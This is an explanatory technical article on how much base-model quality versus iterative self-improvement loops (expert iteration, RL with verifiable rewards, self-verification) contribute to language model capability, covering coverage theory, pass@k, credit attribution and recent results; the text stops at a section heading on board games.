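# Base model quality and iterative self-improvement: how much each contributes to AI capability

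## What is being compared, and how gains are measured

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers can make a model more capable by giving it a better start, mostly through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. They can also put it through a self-improvement loop, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored or filtered, the model is trained on the results, and the cycle repeats. Standard practice now combines both. It is still an open question how far a better loop can make up for a weaker start, and how much of the loop's gain depends on the start.

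### How developers make a language model

During pretraining, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, the average error on held-out text. The error for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 1/4 gives an error of about 1.39 and a probability of 1/2 gives about 0.69. The result of pretraining is a text predictor. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, points out that a predictor continues a prompt instead of answering it. Given "What is 47 + 85?", it may well continue with another exercise, because worksheets list one exercise after another.

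Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but switches to a smaller, more selective dataset, often heavy in mathematics and code. The term has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically shorter than the first and longer than the second, while *OctoThinker* (2025) also lists purposes such as teaching the model to handle longer documents.

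Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts, using the same next-token loss as before. Many developers add preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks, and training increases the probability of outputs that pass an automatic check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this check uses a fixed rule, whereas older methods used a second model trained to predict human preferences.

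The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training, followed by SFT, preference tuning and RL. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days to complete its base stages and about 9 more for post-training, including time spent repeating stages with different settings. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

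The order of training stages also varies. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) pretrained the largest of its six models on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on about 1.9 trillion. The team then trained a separate RL expert for each of five domains, merged the experts' parameters into one model, and ran SFT last to fill the remaining gaps. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data are synthetic, generated by the team's pipelines. Mid-training included transcripts of software agents at work. Ettinger and colleagues likewise included worked reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for later stages.

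So "base model" has to mean the model as it stands when the loop starts. Usually that is straight after pretraining and mid-training, but if SFT comes before the loop, it counts as part of the base. The base may already have been trained on a lot of text written by other models, so an experiment that swaps one base for another also changes that training data.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a base model that is unreliable at carrying is given the problem 47 + 85, whose answer is 132. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The model writes 16 solutions, which differ because each token is chosen with some randomness. Four end in 132, seven end in 122 because the model dropped the carry, and the other five end in various other answers. A verifier, which is whatever judges an output, compares each final answer with the answer key and passes the four that match. Training then changes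 the model. One round consists of generating, checking and training, and it includes thousands of other problems handled the same way. The training is meant to make the model better at carrying in general, not just at this sum.

Methods differ in how they train on the 16 solutions. In expert iteration, a search or repeated sampling finds better outputs than the model usually gives, and the model then learns to imitate them. Here, that means discarding the 12 failures and fine-tuning on the four successes. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did something similar with addition, keeping the written reasoning whenever it led to the right sum. Its 6-billion-parameter model began below 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. After 16 rounds, it reached 89.5% overall on sums of one to five digits. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) sampled many solutions per problem and fine-tuned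 the original base model in every round instead of the latest version, which kept the model from drifting too far toward one task.

The name "expert iteration" comes from work on games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, paired a slow "expert", a search through possible moves, with a fast "apprentice", a network that learned to predict the expert's choices. The improved network then guided the next search. In their account, the apprentice can at most match the expert it copies, so the gap between the two limits the gain from each round. With a language model, the expert is usually a procedure that samples 16 times and keeps the answers that pass a check, though *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses tree search.

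RL also uses the failures. In the common version that Khatri and colleagues start from, each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0, and its "advantage" is that reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four successes in 16, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The basic imitation loop used by Zelikman and colleagues likewise got no signal from problems it never solved, so they showed the model the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there. Singh and colleagues found in early tests that this produced many solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning,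 which checking the final answer can't detect.

Expert iteration and RL are closely related. For Singh and colleagues, the main difference is where the samples come from. Standard RL keeps sampling from the newest model, while their method samples a whole dataset from one frozen version. Even this difference is smaller in large RL runs. Khatri and colleagues let the trainer get up to eight steps ahead of the model that generates the answers, because waiting wastes processor time.

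Self-training, the broadest term, covers any training on labels or answers produced by the model or an earlier version of it, with or without an outside check. Without an answer key, one option is to train the model on its majority answer. In the invented example that answer is 122, so the round would teach the model to drop the carry. Another option is to have the model grade its own work. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures whether this can help by using the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy a model gains when its own judgments filter or reweight its answers. If 25% of its answers are right, and 40% of those it marks as correct are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap of zero means that filtering or reweighting by the model's judgments doesn't improve accuracy.

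In self-play, the model also supplies the situations it learns from, either by playing both sides of a game, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did, or by writing its own problems.

| Method | What the model generates | What checks it | How training uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Answers | Possibly nothing; often a vote or the model itself | Imitates the accepted answers |
| Expert iteration | Many samples, or a search | Answer key, proof checker or game result | Imitates the best outputs |
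| RL with verifiable rewards | Groups of answers from a recent version | An automatic check | Favours answers that beat the group average |
| Self-play | Answers plus the positions or problems | The game's rules, or another verifier | Imitation or RL |
| Distillation | Nothing, in the simplest form | Usually the teacher's quality stands in for a check | Imitates another model |

The table includes distillation for contrast. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. If a teacher writes out the solution to 47 + 85, the student can learn from it even if it could never have solved the problem itself. The boundary between distillation and self-improvement is not always clear in practice. *K2-Horizon* finishes training its smallest model with a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and several teachers supply the training signal. A survey,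 *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), counts outside teachers and verifiers as part of self-improvement so long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision. That definition is sensible for studying automation but bad for dividing credit, because a small model that catches up by copying a large one benefits from the large one's pretraining.

### What a "better base" can mean

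Parameters and training tokens are the easiest to count, but they measure a model's inputs more than its capability. One of the K2 models has about 36 billion parameters but uses fewer than 5 billion for any one token, and it nearly matches a related model that uses 32 billion and was trained on the same data. The finished 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model performs almost as well as a Qwen 3 model of the same size that was trained on roughly six times as many tokens.

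Pretraining loss gets closer to the outcome, but it averages over all text, and a loop cares about rare good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that the quantity to watch is coverage: how much probability the model gives to good answers, including ones it rarely produces. Formally, they draw a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ from the data distribution $\pi$ and ask how often the model $\hat\pi$ makes that response at least $N$ times too rare:

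$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A small value is good because it means that few good responses are out of reach with about $N$ samples. In a graph-reasoning task, the models' fit to the data kept improving over training while coverage sometimes got worse. This shows that a base model with lower loss need not be a better base for a loop, but the task was small and artificial, so it doesn't show that loss is a misleading measure in general.

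The most direct approach is to test the base before the loop starts. Accuracy with one attempt per problem is pass@1. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Each fails with probability $1-p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

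With $p = 0.05$, the model gets the problem right one time in 20. Over 64 attempts the chance of total failure is $0.95^{64}$, about 0.04, so pass@64 is about 0.96. A loop that samples 64 answers will nearly always have a correct one to learn from. With $p = 0.0005$, pass@64 is about 0.03, and most rounds produce no correct answer. Both models usually fail on a single try, but the first is a much better starting point for self-improvement.

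The formula holds for one problem, and putting a benchmark's average accuracy into it gives wrong answers. Imagine two problems, one with $p = 0.1$ and one with $p = 0$. The average is 0.05 again, but pass@64 is almost 1 on one problem and 0 on the other, so the benchmark score is 0.50 and not 0.96. The correct version, as in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), averages $(1-p)^k$ over problems before subtracting it from 1. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show how much this matters. On any single problem the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but a benchmark with enough very hard problems improves much more slowly, along a power law. (They also note that some papers use "coverage" for the share of problems solved within k attempts. That is pass@k under another name.)

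Estimating pass@k by plugging an estimated single-sample success rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a biased result. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) instead drew $n = 200$ programs per problem, counted the $c$ that passed the tests, and computed $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. On three example problems, its single-sample success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The best amount of randomness in sampling also rose with $k$, so a base model tested at the wrong setting can look worse than it is. Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise the right answer among the $k$ samples, so a user who needs one answer and has no answer key will have a much lower success rate.

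If a loop raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, a natural interpretation is sharpening, meaning that the loop made answers the model could already produce more likely without adding new ones. The conclusion can therefore depend on the measure. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, took small models through the whole pipeline on chess instead of text. RL steadily raised pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in all but the smallest model, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16.

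### What a "contribution" can mean

The simplest measure of a loop's contribution is points gained, or accuracy after the loop minus accuracy before it, but this is easy to inflate. Song and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model may score higher only because it has learned the benchmark's answer format. Ettinger and colleagues add that fixing the prompt template can raise scores more than the RL itself, and that test questions leaked into mid-training data can make random rewards appear to work as well as correct ones. This is why they released a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to RL, with training questions screened against the earlier data.

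Points gained also depend on when the loop stops. Khatri and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the whole run:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $C$ is the compute spent. $A$ is the ceiling, the performance the loop would approach with unlimited compute, according to the fitted curve. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which a run has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A run that starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60 reaches 0.40 at $C_{\text{mid}}$. A change that makes the curve steeper and a change that raises the ceiling can look identical early on but lead to different final performance. Only long runs give a reliable estimate of the ceiling. Shen and colleagues instead measured the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute, because most of their runs ended well before levelling off.

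A third option is to measure gains in compute. The standard unit in pretraining research is the compute-equivalent gain. A method that reaches the same performance with half the compute has a gain of 2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gain depends on the performance level chosen. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was about 8 times as efficient as an older type of network at reaching an easy target loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. When comparing a better base model with more self-improvement, the gain may be impossible to calculate, because a weak base may be unable to reach the target however much compute the self-improvement loop uses.

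### Dividing the credit

Even with the measure settled, there may be no single answer to how much the base and the loop each contribute. Here are four invented scores on a test marked out of 100:

| | Before the loop | After the loop | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Strong base | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Gain from the stronger base | 30 | 50 | |

Upgrading the base model and adding the self-improvement loop together raise the score by 70 points. If the base is upgraded first, the upgrade accounts for 30 of those points and the loop for 40. If the loop is added first, it accounts for 20 and the upgrade for 50. The split depends on the order because 20 of the points appear only when a strong base and the loop are combined. The scores provide no basis for preferring either order.

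One solution is to average over the two orders, which gives the loop 30 and the base 40. Economists call this average a Shapley value. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used it to divide progress in image recognition between better algorithms, more compute and more data, and credited algorithms with 25% to 70% in most comparisons. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did the same for pretraining and attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to scaling up compute. Both papers used averaging because their fitted models were nonlinear, so the separate effects didn't simply add up.

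The average is a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't match what a developer would gain from the loop with either base. A developer with the weak base should expect 20 points, and one with the strong base should expect 40. The average also depends on which weak base is used for comparison. Suppose we replace it with an untrained network that scores 0 with or without the loop. The loop then adds 0 points to the untrained network and 40 to the strong base, so its average falls from 30 to 20 and the base is credited with 60, even though the loop is the same.

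Improvements can also yield less together than their separate gains would predict. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to pretraining, they measured a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency, whereas multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7. Measuring whether a base and a loop reinforce each other or overlap requires all four cells of the table, and a study that runs its loop on one base fills only one row.

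Then there is the scale. Points are one choice. Another is error reduction, the share of the remaining mistakes that disappear. A third is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. Three more invented gains show how they disagree:

| Accuracy before and after | Points | Error reduction | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 15 | 16% | **1.56** |
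| 40% to 62% | **22** | 37% | 0.90 |
| 90% to 97% | 7 | **70%** | 1.28 |

Each row comes out ahead on one measure. The choice of measure can even create or remove an interaction between the base and the loop. Suppose the strong base in the earlier example had gone from 40 to 72 instead of 80. In points, the loop would still have helped it more than the weak base, 32 against 20. In odds, the loop would have helped both equally, multiplying the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 3.9.

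In real data too, whether stronger base models gain more from checking their own work can depend on how the gain is measured. Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap in base models from several families, both in plain accuracy and relative to the room left for improvement. The relative measure is useful because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle. With some methods of self-checking, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

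## What theory says a model can gain from its own outputs

There is a simple argument that self-improvement shouldn't work. Everything a model writes comes from its own parameters, so training on those outputs can only give the model back what it already has. Information theory has an exact version of this, the data-processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ can't carry more information about $X$ than $Y$ does:

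$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

If a base model's pretraining text contained no information about a town's population, a model trained only on the base model's outputs won't have any either, however many rounds the training runs.

One reply is that many loops include a verifier, which brings in information from outside the model. In the 47 + 85 example, the answer key determined which four of the 16 solutions were kept, so the new model depends on the key as well as on the base model. But how much the verifier adds also depends on the base model. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and less when one outcome is more likely than the other. Each check carries 0.81 bits on average if the model succeeds a quarter of the time, but only about 0.011 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand tries.

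The other reply also covers loops with no outside verifier. A model may miss an answer for lack of computation, even when it has all the information. It can work out 132 from the rules of addition, but it can't work out the population of an unknown town. A model that has learned those rules but gets the sum right only one time in four could become reliable without new facts. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) build a theory on this idea in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, where a loop without outside feedback extracts "hidden knowledge" that the model has but can't easily express.

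### Sharpening toward the model's own best answer

As a hypothetical example of hidden knowledge, suppose a model begins its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, it is equally likely to produce any of ten continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. After B, it picks one continuation 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with A and never reaches the most likely complete answer.

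Computing the probability of a given answer only requires multiplying its token probabilities, but finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known efficient method works for every model. Huang and colleagues use this difference to explain how a model can be better at judging answers than at writing them. Their loop samples $N$ answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest "self-reward" (a score computed from the model itself) and fine-tunes the model on it. In the theorems, the self-reward is the log-probability of the whole answer.

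Write $y^\star(x)$ for the base model's likeliest answer to prompt $x$. A new model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if it gives that answer a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts:

$$\Pr_x\left[\hat\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\right]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

For practical purposes, a model only needs to give the answer a probability above one half. The right token then has more than half the probability at every step, so greedy decoding finds the answer.

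The cost of getting there depends on the base through a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the likeliest answer has probability 0.1 on every prompt, the coefficient is 10, and if it has probability 0.001, the coefficient is 1,000. Because the formula averages the reciprocals of these probabilities, a few prompts with very low probabilities can dominate it. If the probability is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, the coefficient is 501. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. They also prove that their sample-and-fine-tune loop comes close to that minimum if the trained model can represent the selected answers. So in the worst case, a base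 model with a coefficient 100 times larger needs about 100 times as many samples.

These theorems guarantee that a model will reliably give its most probable answer, but that answer may be wrong, as with the majority vote for 122. To test how often confidence and correctness go together, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable. This beat random sampling every time. The results against greedy decoding were mixed, although each model improved on at least one task. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples rose. For Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers' explanation is that the base model was so poor at the task that its probabilities were a bad guide. With GPT-3.5, this selection rule favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning.

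Fine-tuning on the selected answers preserved some of the benefit. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose 19% over greedy decoding on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 1.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

Huang and colleagues also show that RL with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers can sometimes avoid the dependence on coverage. For a simple class of models with $d$ adjustable parameters, the number of samples this method needs grows only polynomially with $d$, in cases where sample-and-fine-tune needs exponentially many. The result assumes that the most likely answer is clearly more probable than the runner-up. It also doesn't count the computation needed for the optimisation inside each round, which is an important omission.

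### Coverage when a verifier is available

With an outside verifier, the relevant answers are the correct ones, whether or not the model favours them. Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of a good comparison model's responses that the base model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce. They prove that when the base model writes $N$ answers and a verifier picks the best (best-of-$N$ sampling), its expected shortfall from the comparison model is proportional, up to constants, to this share. Good coverage, meaning a small share, is therefore both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to do nearly as well as the comparison model. The theory is less settled for RL, where Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

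They also explain why pretraining on next-token loss should produce coverage. Suppose an event happens 1% of the time. A training set of 50 examples has a 60% chance of missing it, in which case the best fit to the data gives the event probability zero. The KL divergence, the usual measure of the gap between the true and predicted distributions, is then infinite, even though the model fails to cover only 1% of cases. Similarly, a few badly predicted pieces can make the total loss over a text grow with its length while coverage stays good. Their main theorem shows that coverage can improve with more data faster than loss does, and faster still for larger $N$.

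The theorem assumes that some model in the class being trained matches the data distribution exactly. It also assumes that the pretraining data contain good answers to the task, and it gives no guarantee if the data contain no correct responses. If 10% of the responses to a prompt in the data are correct, a model that covers the data well also covers the correct responses, with about ten times the error.

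Earlier work showed that active exploration can keep the number of responses the verifier must score small even when the base model's coverage is poor. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that poor coverage can still force the model to generate many responses. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability that the optimal model gives a response and the probability that the base gives it, where the optimal model is the one with the best reward after a penalty for moving away from the base. In the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must generate at least about as many responses as the coverage coefficient, unless it scores a large share of all possible responses.

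In the proof, one good response is hidden among a huge number of others. An algorithm can either search blindly through parameter settings, which takes time exponential in their number, or keep sampling from the base until the good response turns up. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs an amount of generation proportional to the coverage coefficient, so the limit is nearly tight. It samples many pairs of responses from the base but has a pair scored only when it differs from earlier ones in a direction that the scored data don't yet cover. This reduces the amount of verification, which may be the slow or expensive part if it means running a proof checker or paying an expert, but not the amount of sampling.

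The framework covers only models whose internal features are frozen, with just a final layer left to train, and the algorithm learns about a response's features only by sampling it. The hard case also has a single prompt, with no easier problems to build up from and no worked solution. Foster and colleagues show one way to relax the limit. If the algorithm can explore step by step, and the optimal model can also be written as a step-by-step predictor, the computation needed depends on coverage of each token, which can be far higher than coverage of the whole answer. For example, a base model that gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.9 produces the whole answer only about once in 38,000 tries.

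### How often a round has anything to learn from

A self-improvement loop usually draws a fixed number of samples per problem, so when the base model's coverage is poor, some problems get no correct answer. By the pass@k formula, a base model that succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.1 gets at least one correct answer in 16 samples on about 81% of problems, compared with 1.6% for a model with probability 0.001. The weaker model would need about 1,685 samples per problem, roughly a hundred times as many, to match the stronger model's rate.

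In the common form of RL, a problem also provides no training signal when every sampled answer is correct, because all the advantages are zero. If a model is right 99% of the time and samples 16 answers per problem, all 16 will be correct on about 85% of problems. The signal therefore depends on how well the problems' difficulty matches the base model's ability, and a strong model needs harder problems.

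A controlled experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows that gains from reinforcement learning (RL) depend on whether a model can already sometimes solve the problem, and that this is hard to measure in advance. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the string and adding three to its first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out problems that chained the operations together, even with 64 tries per problem. RL improved only one of them. Qu then showed Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two that had stayed at zero, 100 worked examples of the combined task. Its success rate rose to 6.4%, and RL raised it to 45%. With 300 examples, its success rate was 75% before RL and 99% after.

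The third model, Gemma-3-1B, also started at zero on the held-out problems, yet RL raised it to 48% on average over three runs. Qu later found that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for RL to start improving the model. So a test that finds no successes doesn't prove that a loop will fail, at least on a toy task where the problems are similar.

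### From one round to the next

Gemma's result also shows why the odds for a single round can be misleading. If learning from a few solved problems helps the model solve others, it has more correct answers to train on in the next round. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, work out when this feedback can sustain itself.

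In their model, round $t$ begins with $n$ questions drawn from a distribution $p_0$. The current model $\pi_t$ writes one answer to each, and a verifier accepts the correct ones. The acceptance rate for a question is the chance that the model answers it correctly, and $Z_t$ is the average over all questions. The accepted pairs of question $q$ and answer $a$ follow the distribution

$$D'_t(q,a)=\frac{p_0(q)\,\pi_t(a\mid q)\,\mathbf{1}\{a\text{ is correct}\}}{Z_t}$$

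Training then picks the model that makes the accepted answers most probable, which is called filtered maximum likelihood.

With unlimited data this would work absurdly well. The new model would copy the old one's correct answers, never its wrong ones, and score 100% after one round, however bad the base was, so long as it had some chance on every question. Liu and colleagues conclude that the base's influence has to come from limited data. With $n_t$ accepted answers, they prove that the new score $V_{t+1}$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

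$$V_{t+1}\ge 1-\frac{Z_t}{\alpha_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n_t}}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the acceptance rate on the hardest question. A weak base model gets fewer accepted answers, and those it gets may come mostly from easy questions.

Sampling more answers per question helps by raising the share of questions the model solves and lowering the ratio $Z_t/\alpha_{\min}$. Suppose each sampled answer has a 50% chance of being correct on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. With one sample per question, the model solves 30% of the questions, and the ratio is 3. With 16 samples per question, it solves about 91%, and the ratio falls to 1.1.

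To follow several rounds, Liu and colleagues assume that on all but a small share $\gamma$ of questions, the acceptance rate is at least some fixed fraction of the average score. A model with score $x$ is then guaranteed a score of at least $F(x)$ after the next round, with high probability:

$$F(x)=1-\gamma-\frac{A}{\sqrt{x-B}}$$

$A$ and $B$ both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The square root contains $x$ because a better model gets more answers accepted, and $B$ allows for bad luck in the sample. Applying $F$ again and again gives a guarantee for each later round. With invented values of $\gamma=0.05$, $A=0.2$ and $B=0.02$, it goes like this:

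| Starting score | Guarantee after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Below 0 | None | None |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The guarantee rises from round to round only if the starting score lies between two points where $F(x)=x$, here about 0.07 and 0.71. Below that range, too few answers are accepted to support any guarantee. Above it, the error from limited data is larger than the room left for improvement. Using four times as many questions per round widens the range to about 0.02 to 0.84, so a bigger loop allows a weaker base model. The upper limit stays below $1-\gamma$, here 0.95, no matter how many questions are used.

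Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on six models, with one answer per question. The table gives percent accuracy before and after, on GSM8K and on easy problems from DeepMind Mathematics, a large collection of generated exercises.

| Base model | GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics (easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0 → 2.7 | 18.9 → 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1 → 5.6 | 37.0 → 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.4 → 13.6 | 55.9 → 70.4 |
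| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 → 20.2 | 74.0 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.5 → 30.7 | 85.1 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 38.6 → 43.8 | 97.9 → 96.7 |

On GSM8K, the two weakest bases got slightly worse and the strongest gained most. On the easier exercises, the same weak bases gained 17 points and the strongest lost one. Whether a base is good enough therefore depends on the task. How the gain varies with base strength also depends on how it is measured. On the easier exercises, the gain in points mostly shrank as the base got stronger, but the share of mistakes removed rose steadily from 21% for the smallest model to 52% for Qwen3 8B, before turning negative for the 32B model.

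Larger budgets helped, as predicted. With 600 questions per round, Qwen3 8B's score on GSM8K fell from 27.5% to 23.5%, but with 2,400 it rose to 30.7%. Sampling up to 16 answers per question raised it to 32.9%. That is still below the 32B model's starting score of 38.6%, so a 16-fold increase in sampling didn't make up for the smaller base model.

The GSM8K scores call for some caution. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters scored 63% on GSM8K's training questions, against 6.1% here. A difference that large probably comes from prompting or answer format, and some of the gains may too. The models also come from different families, so they differ in more than their starting scores. Liu and colleagues avoided this second problem by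 training one Llama model on an artificial task, finding shortest paths in graphs. They varied only the difficulty, which gave starting scores from 6% to 78%. Scores were unstable and sometimes collapsed at the hardest settings, declined at the easiest, and improved and then levelled off in between.

This agrees with the theory in outline, but $F$ gives a lower bound, not a prediction. A model that starts outside the range may still improve, though the theorem no longer guarantees it. A base model with a better guarantee than another won't necessarily finish higher. The upper limit also applies only to the guarantee, so it doesn't show that a real model must stop there, although Liu and colleagues describe self-improvement as "inherently bounded" because of it. It is also impossible to tell whether a real model falls inside the range without values for $\gamma$, $|\Pi|$ and the other constants.

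The theory also suggests that starting with easy questions can help a weak base model without changing the base itself. Liu and colleagues prove that moving from easy to hard questions can give a better guarantee than a constant mixture, if the steps in difficulty are moderate and there are enough questions. With Qwen3 8B, a mostly staged order beat the mixture by 17 points on one type of arithmetic problem, but a fully staged order did nearly 7 points worse than the mixture on finding integer roots.

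### When the model is its own verifier

Liu and colleagues assume a verifier that is always right. Sun and colleagues model a loop in which the same network solves problems and judges the solutions, so that both abilities change as training goes on. They measure the solver by $U_s$, the average negative log-probability of an ordinary answer, and the verifier by $U_v$, the same quantity for the answer that the model selects from several. Lower is better for both. Two equations describe training:

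$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx k(U_s-U_v)-b$$

The gap between solver and verifier drives improvement in both. Because Sun and colleagues assume that the solver learns faster ($\alpha>\beta$), the gap shrinks and progress slows exponentially toward a limit:

$$U_{s,\infty}=\frac{\alpha U_{v,0}-\beta U_{s,0}+\alpha b/k}{\alpha-\beta}$$

Sun and colleagues chose these equations by analogy with potential energy in physics rather than deriving them from how networks learn. The limit depends entirely on the base model's starting values and the fitted constants. With $\alpha=3$, $\beta=1$ and $b=0$, a base model that starts with $U_s=10$ and $U_v=8$ ends at 7, where lower is better. Improving the starting verifier to $U_v=7$ lowers the limit to 5.5. But worsening the starting solver to $U_s=12$ also lowers the limit, to 6. This result follows from the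 assumption that a wider gap makes both abilities improve faster, and it is hard to believe of real models. The equations are safer for describing one model's training curve than for choosing between base models.

Exponential curves fitted ten epochs of Phi-4-mini's training with $R^2$ above 0.9, although many smooth curves that level off would fit about ten points that closely. Accuracy improved along with confidence, from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K, both measured on the training questions. Sun and colleagues also compared three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. The one without mathematical mid-training had the largest gap and improved fastest, while the one that had already been through RL improved slowest. Fast early gains here reflect how much easy improvement was left, and a base model that makes them may still end up weaker than the others.

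The theoretical model also predicts that a better outside verifier should raise the limit, and that the timing of the outside help shouldn't matter. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Timing made a difference of at most 2.2 points. On MATH, the outside answers raised Phi-4-mini's score by 1.2 points and Llama 3.2 3B's by 3.4, compared with what each reached alone. On GSM8K, they raised Phi's score by 0.1 and lowered Llama's by 0.8. DeepSeek-V3 itself scored 91% on GSM8K, only slightly above the 89% that both small models reached alone.

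## Board games and learning from a random start

Board games are the limiting case for comparing the base model with the self-improvement loop, because there is no useful base and the loop has to produce all of the skill. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, began with random parameters and ended up beating the strongest existing Go program by 89 games to 11. It did so even though, in theory, a loop has little to work with when its base model almost never succeeds.

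### From human games to random play

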